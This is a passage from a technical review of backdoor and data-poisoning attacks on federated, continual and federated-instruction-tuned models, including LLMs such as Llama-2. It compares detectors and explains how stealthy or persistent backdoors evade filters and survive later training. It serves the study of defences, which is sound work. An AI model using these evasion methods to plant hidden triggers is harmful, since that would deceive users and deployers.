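Suppose six phones send updates with two parameters, one for a common word and one for a dialect word. Phones A to D belong to typical users. Phone E belongs to an honest user who writes in dialect. An attacker controls phone F and has kept its update close to a typical one.

| Phone | Update | Cosine distance to the nearest other phone |
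|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 0.007 |
| B | (9, 2) | 0.003 |
| C | (10, 3) | 0.002 |
| D | (8, 3) | 0.002 |
| E (honest, dialect) | (2, 9) | 0.405 |
| F (malicious) | (9, 4) | 0.002 |

The cluster must contain at least four phones. A, B, C, D and F form a cluster, so the server accepts F, which is malicious, and rejects E, which is honest. Its detection precision and recall are therefore both zero. Clipping then shortens F's update only from 9.8 to 9.5. The dialect parameter moves by 2.5, whereas the average of the five honest phones would have moved it by 3.6. If this happens every round, the model will never learn the dialect properly, though its overall accuracy may hardly change.

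FLAME made the same sort of mistake in the tests by Dao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed patch as the trigger, it caught 11.5% of malicious updates. Its precision was 4.1%, well below the 15% expected from random rejection. These figures imply that it rejected about four of the ten updates in a typical round, nearly all of them honest. Removing four honest updates strengthens the attack by raising a single attacker's share of the average from 10% to 17%. In rounds without an attacker, FLAME rejected 39% of updates, close to the maximum of just under half that its rule allows.

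It did better on handwriting, where it caught 69% of malicious updates, although its precision was still only 13.5%. DeepSight, which examines the returned models more closely before clustering them, varied even more. It caught 10% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 94% on handwriting, where its 58% precision was the best of any detector in that test. It rejected 26% of updates in rounds without an attacker. Xu and colleagues also found it much slower than FLAME, at 366 seconds compared with 0.3 seconds.

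### Inconsistency over time

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past ones and flags clients whose actual updates don't match. Like momentum, it relies on each client's behaviour over many rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues report that the detector had a recall of 20% and a precision of 40% for all five attacks they tried, though the attacks differ greatly. This suggests that it flagged much the same clients regardless of what they sent. On handwriting, its precision was about 11%, no better than chance. Sparse client histories probably contributed, since the test covered 100 rounds with 30 of 3,550 clients in each, and the average client took part less than once. The method seems better suited to a few hospitals that take part in every round. Its false-alarm rate in rounds without an attacker was 5%, among the lowest.

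### Frequencies and signs

FreqFed, a detector from 2024, treats a model's parameters as a signal, much as image compression treats a row of pixels. It splits the signal into low and high frequencies, clusters the clients by their low frequencies, and treats the largest cluster as benign. Reordering the units in a layer would change these frequencies without changing what the model computes, but the server can still compare clients because they all share the same order.

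Other methods check whether clients agree on the sign of each parameter's change. Robust learning rate, an aggregation rule that Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel proposed in 2021, reverses the server's step for any parameter on which too few clients agree. With ten clients, for example, the server would raise a parameter that nine updates raise, but might lower one that only six raise. This should stop a backdoor that only a few clients support from growing.

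But updates from honest clients with different data also disagree on many parameters. In tests without an attacker, Xu and colleagues found that the rule reduced accuracy from 92% to 80% on CIFAR-10, and from 71% to 46% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. In a similar test by Dao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 75% to 28%.

AlignIns (2025) uses signs to filter out whole updates. It checks how well an update's direction matches the current model's, and whether the signs of the update's most important entries match the majority's. An update that stands out on either measure is suspect. Neither Dao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues included FreqFed or AlignIns in their comparisons, although Xu, Zhang and Hu had developed AlignIns. Their tests did include SignGuard, an older sign-based filter, and their stealthy attack succeeded against it more than 99% of the time on both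 datasets.

### Planted tasks

In BackdoorIndicator (2024), the server uses images unlike anything in the clients' data to train the model on a small extra task before sending it out. When the clients return their models, the server tests how well each one still performs the task. Honest training and backdoor training should affect this performance differently, so the server doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's chosen label. The method also doesn't rely on malicious updates looking unusual.

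In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, the detector caught between 94% and 100% of malicious updates for four of the five attacks, and 67% for the fixed patch. Its high recall came from rejecting almost every update, including 99.1% of those in rounds without an attacker. Its precision was only 11% to 14%, slightly less than random rejection would achieve, and the final model was only 61% accurate, compared with 71% to 74% for the other detectors.

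FLAME is a published method, so it is surprising that it would be unusable in practice. Poor tuning may be partly to blame. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their code may contain errors. They add that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings, so bad settings could make it reject honest clients.

### Did the attacks still work?

A detector can catch many malicious updates and still fail to stop the backdoor. Dao and colleagues therefore also measured the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of poisoning. They used five kinds of trigger. Besides the fixed patch, the split patch and the rare inputs of edge-case attacks, they included A3FL and IBA, two attacks that keep adjusting the trigger itself to suit the current model. The results for the six detectors on CIFAR-10 were:

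| Detector | Fixed patch | Split patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84% | 50% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68% | 24% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| RFLBAT | 39% | 17% | 47% | 94% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12% | 3% | 35% | 61% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 82% | 2% | 24% | 17% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 52% | 30% | 42% | 94% | 100% |

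Multi-Krum appears to be the best detector, with recall and precision of 82% to 85% for every attack, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. This also explains its false-alarm rate of 0% in rounds without an attacker, because with a count of zero it rejected nothing. On handwriting, where it was also given the count, it caught 26% of malicious updates with the fixed patch and 0.2% with IBA. Random choice would have caught about 10%, so IBA's updates must have been closer to the other updates than most honest ones were.

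In experiments by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught more than 80% of the malicious updates in both the A3FL and IBA attacks. This contradicts their conclusion that the two attacks reduce every detector's precision and recall to almost random levels. IBA still succeeded, partly because its trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. To that extent the trigger is an adversarial example, and inspecting client updates could not prevent it.

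The aggregation rules produced a different pattern. The next table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 and the number of clean rounds, out of 300, for which the fixed patch still worked more than half the time.

| Server's rule | Fixed patch | Rounds it lasted | Split patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | 263 | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 6 | 16% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
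| Geometric median | 81% | 70 | 62% | 54% | 99% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 20 | 42% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 0 | 2% | 33% | 32% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 30 | 23% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11% | 97 | 23% | 3% | 65% | 61% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 127 | 10% | 47% | 90% | 100% |

Several robust rules made the fixed patch more successful during the attack but much shorter-lived afterwards. Differences in server learning rate may partly explain this. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a backdoor take hold and fade sooner, and they fixed the rate only for the defences that use one. Averages can also hide large changes between rounds, as the row for robust learning rate shows. The patch's success rate was 11% at the end of the attack, but it had reached 100% at some point and exceeded 50% in 97 of the later rounds. A model released in one of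 those rounds would have contained a working backdoor.

The ranking changed when malicious clients took part in only one round and enlarged their updates. The attack then succeeded 99% of the time under plain averaging, 1% under the trimmed mean, and never under norm clipping. Krum went from one of the best rules to one of the worst, with a 76% attack success rate, because the enlarged updates were close to each other and Krum selected from among them. The attack succeeded every time under FoolsGold, for which Fung and colleagues had left enlarged updates to other defences.

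The split patch did worse than the fixed one on CIFAR-10, and on handwriting it failed under every aggregation rule, including plain averaging. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random sampling. When they had all the attackers act in the same rounds, as in the original experiments, the split patch worked better and lasted longer.

They also ran attacks with enlarged updates on two small language models, a next-word predictor for Reddit posts and a tweet classifier. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time and continued to do so through 200 rounds of clean training.

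### Errors in earlier experiments

Some disagreements between papers come from faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks added the trigger after preparing the image for the network, but a real attacker can only change the image before that step. The official code for A3FL also allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this.

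The code for 3DFed, an attack built to evade detectors, miscalculated the distances between clusters. This error badly impaired DeepSight's ability to find malicious updates, making it look worse than it was. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test the backdoor, so its results don't show whether the backdoor works on new inputs.

Studies also make different design choices, which can affect the results as much as errors do. In some studies all malicious clients share one dataset, while in others each has its own. Dao and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors persist. When the attackers' data differ, their updates point in different directions and alter more of the parameters that honest clients also use, so later training erases the backdoor more easily.

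### False alarms and heterogeneous data

Xu and colleagues measured false alarms during an attack. Malicious clients added images unrelated to the task to their data, such as handwritten digits for a photograph classifier, and gave them all one label. Any handwritten digit then worked as a trigger. In a stealthier version, the clients also kept their models close to ones they had trained honestly. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. On CIFAR-10, the two filters performed as follows.

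| Attack | Filter | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Multi-Krum | 94.5% | 38.9% |
| Plain | FLAME | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Stealthy | Multi-Krum | 39.5% | 52.6% |
| Stealthy | FLAME | 36.8% | 39.3% |

Against the stealthy attack, both filters rejected honest clients more often than malicious ones, and the backdoor worked nearly every time. Detection succeeded against the plain attack, but many honest clients were rejected too. With 16 honest and four malicious clients, Multi-Krum's figures imply that it kept ten of the 20 updates in every round, so it had to reject at least six honest clients (37.5%) even if it caught every attacker. FLAME rejected about eight clients per round in both attacks. These false alarms come largely from how many updates the filters discard, and only partly from how they rank them.

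Overall accuracy barely reflects this. With no attacker present, Multi-Krum and FLAME each lower accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, though they lower it by three and six points respectively on CIFAR-100. Losing half of the honest updates matters little if the rest contain the same information. It mainly harms clients whose data nobody else has, like the dialect writer in the earlier example, and an average over all test pictures mostly hides that harm.

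In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues found that the filters worked much better when clients had similar data. They used 100 clients, sampled 20 per round and ran the stealthy attack once with similar data across clients and once with heterogeneous data. With similar data, Multi-Krum and FLAME let through less than 2% of malicious updates. The attack success rates were 8% and 10%, no higher than the 10% with a perfect filter. With heterogeneous data, the filters let through 44% and 65% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was almost 100%.

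Different attacks also get past different filters. Updates in the style of "A Little Is Enough", which stay within the normal variation of honest clients, passed Multi-Krum 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 but FLAME only 28% of the time. Neurotoxin updates passed Multi-Krum 45% of the time and FLAME 69%. Both filters blocked every update from an attack that simply enlarged its updates, so a test using only that attack would have made both look perfect.

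Xu and colleagues propose a detector called BNGuard. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance of the values that pass through them. Training on unrelated images shifts these statistics. For each client, BNGuard summarises the statistics of the first batch normalisation layer in four numbers. It then uses these numbers to sort the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger one. Across three settings, it rejected 98.5% of malicious updates and 0.8% of honest ones.

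These are the best figures for any detector in the two comparisons, but Xu and colleagues designed BNGuard for this attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. It also discards the smaller of two groups, which, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, means rejecting honest clients when nobody is attacking. It needs batch normalisation, which most large language models lack.

### What each method needs

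The table includes the geometric median for contrast, because it can work under secure aggregation.

| Method | Data the server needs | Needs to see individual updates | What it assumes about clients | Main weakness in tests or by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | None | Yes | Colluders send similar updates, and honest clients hold every class; no honest majority needed | A lone attacker, or enlarged updates |
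| FLTrust | About 100 clean, representative examples | Yes | Honest updates point roughly the same way as the server's; no honest majority needed | Unrepresentative server data |
| FLAME | None | Yes | Honest majority with similar updates | Heterogeneous data, restrained attackers |
| DeepSight | None | Yes | Honest majority | Low recall on CIFAR-10, slow |
| Multi-Krum | None | Yes | Honest majority, and a known limit on the number of attackers | Heterogeneous data, restrained attackers |
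| FLDetector | None | Yes | Clients return often enough to build up a history | Large populations with few repeat visits |
| FreqFed | None | Yes | Honest majority | Absent from both comparisons |
| Robust learning rate | None | Yes | Most honest clients agree on signs | Large loss of clean accuracy |
| AlignIns | None | Yes | Honest majority | Absent from both comparisons |
| BackdoorIndicator | Images unrelated to the task | Yes | Backdoor training leaves a mark on the planted task | Rejected nearly all honest updates |
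| BNGuard | None | Yes | Honest majority, and a model with batch normalisation | Untested against an adaptive attack |
| Geometric median | None | No | Honest majority | Fixed patches and optimised triggers |

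## Experiments on continual learners

Detectors of malicious updates compare clients with one another. A model that learns tasks in sequence often has only one supplier at a time, so there is no other supplier to compare it with. Training in sequence also spreads the damage, because poison in one task can make the model forget earlier ones.

Methods that prevent forgetting help with this only in part. Suppose that a parameter $w$ should equal 1 for every honest task, and that one poisoned task pulls it towards 3. The learner penalises any move away from the value that the previous task left behind:

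$$L = (w - \text{target})^2 + \lambda\,(w - w_{\text{previous}})^2$$

The loss is lowest at $w = (\text{target} + \lambda w_{\text{previous}})/(1+\lambda)$, which gives the following values.

| | Weak protection ($\lambda = 1$) | Strong protection ($\lambda = 9$) |
|---|---|---|
| After the poisoned task | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| After one clean task | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| After two | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| After three | 1.13 | 1.15 |

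The strongly protected learner absorbs less of the poison but holds on to it, and after three clean tasks it has the larger error.

### How a replay buffer can magnify poison

Suppose ten of the 10,000 examples in a stream are poisoned, or 0.1%. If all ten end up in a replay buffer of 200 examples, they make up 5% of what the model rehearses, fifty times their share of the stream.

A buffer that picks its examples at random would hold an average of 0.2 of the ten poisoned examples, and about 82% of the time it would hold none. The danger is greater when the learner is more likely to store difficult examples, since these include mislabelled ones. Repetition also adds to the danger. If the learner rehearses 32 stored examples at each of 10,000 later steps, it trains on each example in the buffer about 1,600 times, so even one poisoned example is used far more often than it would have been in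 the stream.

In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this argument about contaminated buffers, but their experiments don't isolate the buffer's effect. They put a small patch on 5% of the images in every task and trained five standard learners, each with a 500-example buffer. The attack success rate ranged from 13% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.8% to 45% on CIFAR-100. The learner with the highest rate on CIFAR-10 had the lowest on CIFAR-100. A direct test would hold the stream fixed and vary only the poison in the buffer.

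### Attacks that cause forgetting

Most early attacks on continual learners were designed to make them forget. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) added triggered examples to the training stream so that the model would later make mistakes on triggered inputs from its first task, which they described as implanting a false memory. Li and Ditzler (2022) used access to the trained model to craft examples that damaged its performance on earlier tasks. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) also uses the trained model, to recover information about earlier tasks, but poisons only the current task's data.

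Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) attacked continual learners that rehearse generated imitations of old examples. The attacker alters the training images by adding a pattern that affects the labels. The classifier first learns from images with the pattern, but the generator fails to reproduce it, so during rehearsal the classifier trains on ordinary-looking images with the wrong labels. The damage therefore appears only after the poisoned task is over.

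*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) compares what these attackers need and proposes a threat model in which the attacker needs less.

| Attack | Tasks whose data the attacker can reach | Needs the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues, 2020 | Several | No |
| Li and Ditzler, 2022 | Several | Yes |
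| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | One | No |
| *BrainWash*, 2024 | One | Yes |
| Pawlak and colleagues, 2025 | One | No |

All but the last of these studies assume that the model receives a label at test time identifying the task each input belongs to. Pawlak and colleagues study the harder case, in which the model must choose among all the classes it has learned.

### One blurred task

In the experiments, the attacker supplies the images for a single task and degrades them with a standard effect such as blurring, but keeps the labels correct. The simpler attack blurs every image. The "bait" version blurs only half of the classes, so that the model learns to tell the classes apart by their sharpness and neglects what the images show.

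The next table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with bait in the third. One of the ten classes, or 10% of the training images, was blurred. The sequential learner used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which stores no old examples and trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on the new images.

| Classes | All tasks together, clean | All tasks together, poisoned | In sequence, clean | In sequence, poisoned |
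|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned task | 93.4% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| In the poisoned task | 93.6% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| After the poisoned task | 92.4% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| All | 93.1% | 83.8% | 60.5% | 46.0% |

When the model trained on all tasks at once, the blurred images reduced accuracy only on their own task. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, they lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on earlier classes and 13.7 on later ones. LwF may explain part of the harm to earlier classes, because it trains the model to reproduce the old model's outputs on the new images. If those images are blurred, LwF protects the old behaviour on blurred images but not on sharp ones.

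Stronger protection against forgetting shifted the damage from future tasks to past ones. On CIFAR-100, raising the weight on old answers tenfold increased the damage to past tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and reduced the damage to future tasks from 12.6 to 7.4. A model with weak protection has already forgotten much of what it learned on past tasks, so poisoning can do less further damage to them.

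The "devastating effects" in the paper's title depend heavily on the learner. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, reached only 18.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The bait lowered this to 14.8%, and blurring the whole task made no real difference. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks lowered EWC's accuracy by one or two points and LwF's by nine or ten.

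Storing clean examples prevented the wider damage. With 2,000 stored examples and otherwise ordinary training, the bait changed accuracy on earlier CIFAR-10 classes from 73.9% to 73.8% and on later ones from 86.4% to 86.9%. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection is unrealistic, because with only one poisoned task the buffer is certain to be clean when that task begins. After that task the buffer presumably held some blurred images, yet accuracy on later classes still did not fall. Mislabelled examples or triggers might have a different effect, because blurred images with correct labels still teach the model something correct about their classes.

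### Why filters for mostly clean data fail

Most defences that clean a dataset look for a minority of unusual examples. If a stream has 50 tasks of 1,000 images each and an attacker poisons every image in one task, the poisoned images make up 2% of the stream but 100% of the data available to the learner during that task. A filter that removes the most unusual 5% of that task would discard 50 images and leave 950 poisoned ones for training. If the attacker poisoned 70% of the task, the filter might well flag the clean 30% as anomalous.

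Ordinary quality checks fail for the same reason. A developer usually measures accuracy on a held-out part of each new task's data, and if the supplier blurred all the images, the held-out ones are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues found that the model scored reasonably well on blurred images and much worse on clean ones. The developer has no record of how hard the task should have been, so a reasonable score raises no suspicion.

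The attack also works only where these filters are weakest. When the attacker blurred 80% of the images in the chosen classes instead of all of them, most of the effect disappeared. The remaining sharp images were apparently enough for the model to learn what the classes looked like.

Their own defence works on each task as a whole. The learner saves a copy of the model before each task. After training, it measures how far the average activity in each layer has shifted and keeps a running total of these shifts across the layers. If the total climbs more steeply than on an early task known to be clean, the learner restores the saved copy and skips the task.

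With the simplest threshold, the check caught 80% of fully blurred tasks and 60% of those with bait, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues state that 8% of the tasks in this test were poisoned, but the published rates fit 20 poisoned tasks and 45 clean ones, or 31%. With those counts, 12 of the 13 alarms in the bait test would be correct. If 8% of tasks were poisoned, only about 70% of alarms would be correct. The model loses a whole task of honest data with each false alarm. Pawlak and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the check. Milder blurring would be harder to notice, though it also does less harm.

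### Backdoors built to outlast later tasks

Forgetting should weaken a backdoor, since training on later tasks overwrites it along with everything else. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) reports that three ordinary backdoors planted in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks all failed after two or three more tasks. It also shows that, on an image of a dog previously classified as a cat, the model's attention moved from the trigger to the dog's face.

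The backdoors' average success rates suggest a slower decline. Under LwF, the three backdoors averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks. A backdoor that averaged 75% must have averaged at least 58% over the last three tasks, even if it worked perfectly during the first two. The picture of the dog shows when the attack failed on that one picture.

To make a backdoor last, Guo and colleagues looked for neurons that later training changes little. In one network, the neurons most important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. Continual learners are designed to preserve these important neurons, so they also help protect a backdoor stored there. The attack is the counterpart of Neurotoxin, the federated attack that avoids the parameters honest clients change most.

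Two attacks are based on this idea. In the blind-task backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss but never sees the data or the model. The altered code runs during every task. In the latent-task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task, and all other tasks are trained honestly. The attacker poisons about 5% of that task's examples, and more for some triggers.

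Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack on six learners. EWC, LwF and synaptic intelligence limit changes to what the model has learned. Context-dependent gating switches on different neurons for each task. The other two replay old data, one from a buffer and the other from a generator. The tests used a fixed patch as the trigger and covered two image networks and three datasets. The average success rate over all tasks was between 82% and 95%. Clean accuracy fell by about 4% to 5% in three of the four groups of results and rose slightly in the fourth. The blind attack did about as well.

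| Trigger | Learners tested | Success of the latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | All six | 82% to 95% |
| Patch with random position and colours | LwF, generated replay | 2 to 5 points below the fixed patch |
| Real object in photographs | LwF, generated replay | 86% and 82% |
| Name added to newsgroup posts | Context-dependent gating | 93% on average, 85% in the tenth task |

The test with the real object used 200 photographs, which makes it more convincing than tests with triggers added by software. The newsgroup test used BERT, a small language model, to sort posts by subject.

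Two defences barely reduced the latent attack's success rate, which was 90% without a defence, 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that determines the model's answer wherever it is pasted. I-BAU searches for small changes that produce wrong answers and retrains the model to resist them. Before each test, Guo and colleagues added a term to the attack's training to help it evade that defence. This is a fair adaptive attack, but the results show little about how the defences would do against an attacker who hadn't prepared for them. Both tests used one network, one dataset and LwF.

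One poisoned task can therefore be enough if the attacker runs the training for that task. Someone who only supplies images cannot choose which neurons store the backdoor, so the latent attack better fits an attacker who publishes a pretrained model that others continue to train.

Results from Lin and colleagues also cast doubt on how well the latent attack works in other settings. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 20% of the time against the buffer-based learner that Guo and colleagues had attacked with 93% success. The learners Lin and colleagues tested shared a large pretrained network with frozen parameters, which leaves an attacker far fewer neurons to use.

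### Twenty-five pictures

Freezing a network does not by itself make a continual learner safe from poisoning. Prompt-based continual learners keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only a pool of short vectors, called prompts. For each image, the learner selects the prompts that match it best and feeds them into the network with the image. Because the network stays fixed and the pool retains information from earlier tasks, these learners forget little and need no replay buffer. This suits developers who are not allowed to store their suppliers' data.

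*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) tested an attack in which the attacker supplies the images of one class, cannot change labels and knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker trains a stand-in learner on public images and designs a faint pattern that steers it towards particular prompts. The stand-in keeps learning new data while the attacker adjusts the pattern, so the final pattern has already had to survive some continual training.

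The attacker then put the pattern on 25 pictures, or 0.1% of ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues attacked six prompt-based learners and split the 200 classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The attack's average success rate was above 93% in 17 of the 18 combinations, and clean accuracy never fell by much more than one point. The exception was a learner that blends all its prompts instead of selecting a few. Its success rate was 98% with five tasks and 97% with ten, but 71% with twenty.

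With five poisoned pictures, the attack had success rates of 91% to 92% on two of the learners. With none, the rate was zero. This control matters because the first version of the pattern succeeded on some clean models as much as 97% of the time, which made it an adversarial example rather than a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues changed how they optimised the pattern until it had no effect on unpoisoned models. They also used a stronger version at test time than in the poisoned pictures, so the rates don't apply to a pattern that is equally faint in both.

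Comparison with an older attack that has similar restrictions shows how continually training the stand-in model helps. On bird photographs split into five tasks, the older attack had a high success rate at first but fell to averages between 10% and 58%, while the new attack stayed above 99%.

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, did not flag the poisoned model after the first, fifth or tenth task. STRIP, which blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually constant, also missed the attack. Fine-tuning on 1,200 clean images left the attack's success rate at 97% or more. Feature shift tuning, a harsher method that resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old values, reduced the success rate to zero. However, clean accuracy fell from about 62% to between 54% and 57% with 1,200 clean images, and to about 41% in one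 test with 600. Feature shift tuning also needs stored examples from every task, and these developers chose their continual learning method to avoid storing them.

The model kept selecting the same prompt for triggered images, which it seldom used for clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a defender could watch for this pattern or remove rarely used prompts, but they did not test either defense.

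### Purifying each task

The method that Lin and colleagues propose filters each task before the model learns it. It also uses a frozen pretrained network, and adds a small module, called an expert, for every task. The steps are:

1. The network converts each image into a list of features, and the method splits every class into two clusters. Images with the same trigger should resemble each other, so it treats the tighter cluster as suspicious. If the two clusters are nearly equal in size and the class isn't unusually large, it keeps the whole class.
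2. A new expert trains on the images that remain.
3. The most confident expert relabels each suspicious image. The image returns to the training set only if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a typical member of its new class.
4. At test time, the method sends each input to the expert whose class averages lie closest to it.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of every task and tried three attacks on three datasets. The attack success rate never exceeded 1.2%, and clean accuracy was between 91% and 99%. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, repeated with three random seeds, removing the filtering and relabelling raised the success rate from 0.08% to 27.5% and hardly changed accuracy.

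Relabelling the suspicious images seems to matter less than the name "selective recovery" suggests. In the three-seed test, accuracy was 91.4% without relabelling and 91.2% with it. In another test, relabelling raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, but that version of the method chose experts by their confidence. When the method chooses experts by distance, discarding the suspicious images appears to work about as well as relabelling them.

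The comparisons with eleven other methods are less reliable. Each entry comes from a single run, and the new method trained for six passes over the data while the others were nominally limited to one. One of the other methods has the same accuracy and the same success rate, to two decimal places, on two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. Another scores 39% on clean CIFAR-100 but 74% when the data contain a backdoor.

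Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the filter, such as by choosing a trigger that leaves an image's features almost unchanged. The filter also relies on each class still containing a clean cluster. If a supplier has blurred every image in a class, both clusters are poisoned, and the filter keeps one of them. Filtering within tasks and checking whole tasks therefore cover different attacks, so a careful developer would want both.

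### Continual learning by many clients

Federated continual learning combines the two risks. Suppose two of 100 clients are attackers, and only four clients, including both attackers, have data for a new task. Attackers then make up 2% of all clients but 50% of those with data for the task. An aggregation rule that needs an honest majority has one across all 100 clients, but not among the four whose updates teach the new classes. Those four updates may also look like outliers compared with the other clients' updates.

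There is little direct evidence on this combination. Li and colleagues' survey of continual learning across devices discusses a study of data poisoning, which covers flipped labels and random noise added to parameters. It also discusses a study of backdoors, including a version that trains its updates to look normal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proposes one of the only two defences that Pawlak and colleagues list for continual learning, both of which are limited to backdoors.

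### Benchmarks with known boundaries

Nearly all of these experiments use collections of small or medium-sized images, divided into 5 to 20 tasks with clear boundaries. The defences depend on those boundaries, because a learner can restore the model it had before a bad task only if it knows when that task began. If an attacker's 1,000 images arrive 30 a day, mixed with everyone else's, there is no single task to undo. But clean images of the same classes would arrive alongside them, and in the blurring experiments a modest share of clean images was enough to weaken the attack.

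In most of the benchmarks, each class also appears in only one task, whereas classes in real data streams recur. A road-sign classifier, for example, will see stop signs again, and new examples with correct labels would repair some of the damage, as honest clients' pictures of dogs did in the federated experiments. Such examples would do less against a backdoor.

Twenty tasks is also a small number for a model that learns every day. The prompt attack had its weakest results on the longest sequence, and none of these studies tracked a backdoor through hundreds of updates. Only the newsgroup test uses text, and classifying text into twenty subjects is much narrower than the work of a chatbot that is fine-tuned repeatedly.

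## Experiments on language models trained by many parties

In federated instruction tuning, several organisations jointly adapt a pretrained language model to follow requests. Each client trains a LoRA adapter on its own examples of requests and good answers, and the server averages the adapters. A backdoor can make the model produce whole answers, such as insults, advertisements or instructions for a crime.

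### Poisoned data in honest hands

Most experiments on federated backdoors give the attacker control of some clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) instead assumes that every client is honest. The attacker publishes poisoned examples in places where clients collect training data, and the clients unknowingly train on them.

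In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions. Ten clients with similar data trained rank-4 adapters for 100 rounds. When 2% of each client's data was poisoned, the attack succeeded over 70% of the time. The success rate levelled off near 95% once the poisoned share reached 6%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. As a trigger, an ordinary adverb worked about as well as strings of letters that never appear in normal text. Trivia questions probably seldom include the adverb, so training on clean data had little chance to weaken its effect.

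The attack succeeded much more often when more clients had poisoned data. When one client in ten had 10% of its examples poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. When four in ten did, it succeeded more than 60% of the time. The total share of poisoned examples also rose, from 1% to 4%. But spreading the poison probably helps in itself, because 2% spread over all ten clients seems to have worked at least as well as 4% held by four of them. A possible reason, based on the logistic model of a trigger, is that a poisoned example has less effect once the trained model already gives the attacker's answer, so many of them on one client are partly redundant.

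To explain how the backdoor develops, Zhao and colleagues define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They average the updates from the affected clients, average those from the clean clients, and take the difference as the direction in which the backdoor pulls:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{affected}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar{\Delta}_{\text{affected}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

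The ratio compares the part of the combined update $\Delta$ that lies along this direction with the rest of it:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{proj}_{\hat{v}}\,\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{proj}_{\hat{v}}\,\Delta \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the clean clients' updates average (4, 0) and the affected clients' updates average (4, 2), so the backdoor direction is (0, 1). If two of ten clients are affected, the combined update is (4, 0.4) and the ratio is 0.16/16, or 0.01. If four are affected, the combined update is (4, 0.8) and the ratio is 0.04. Doubling the number of affected clients quadruples the ratio because it compares squared lengths. Zhao and colleagues instead predicted and measured a roughly linear increase until half of the clients were affected, followed by a decline. They attribute the decline to measurement, since the average of the few remaining clean clients is an unreliable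 baseline.

The ratio rises quickly early in training and then decays slowly. At first the model almost never gives the attacker's intended output on triggered examples, so the affected clients all send large updates in the same direction. Once the model has learned the backdoor, those examples produce almost no loss, and the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. A low ratio late in training therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor has gone. Detectors that inspect updates have the strongest signal in the early rounds, and a server that starts checking later may find nothing unusual. The ratio itself can't serve as a detector, because calculating it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

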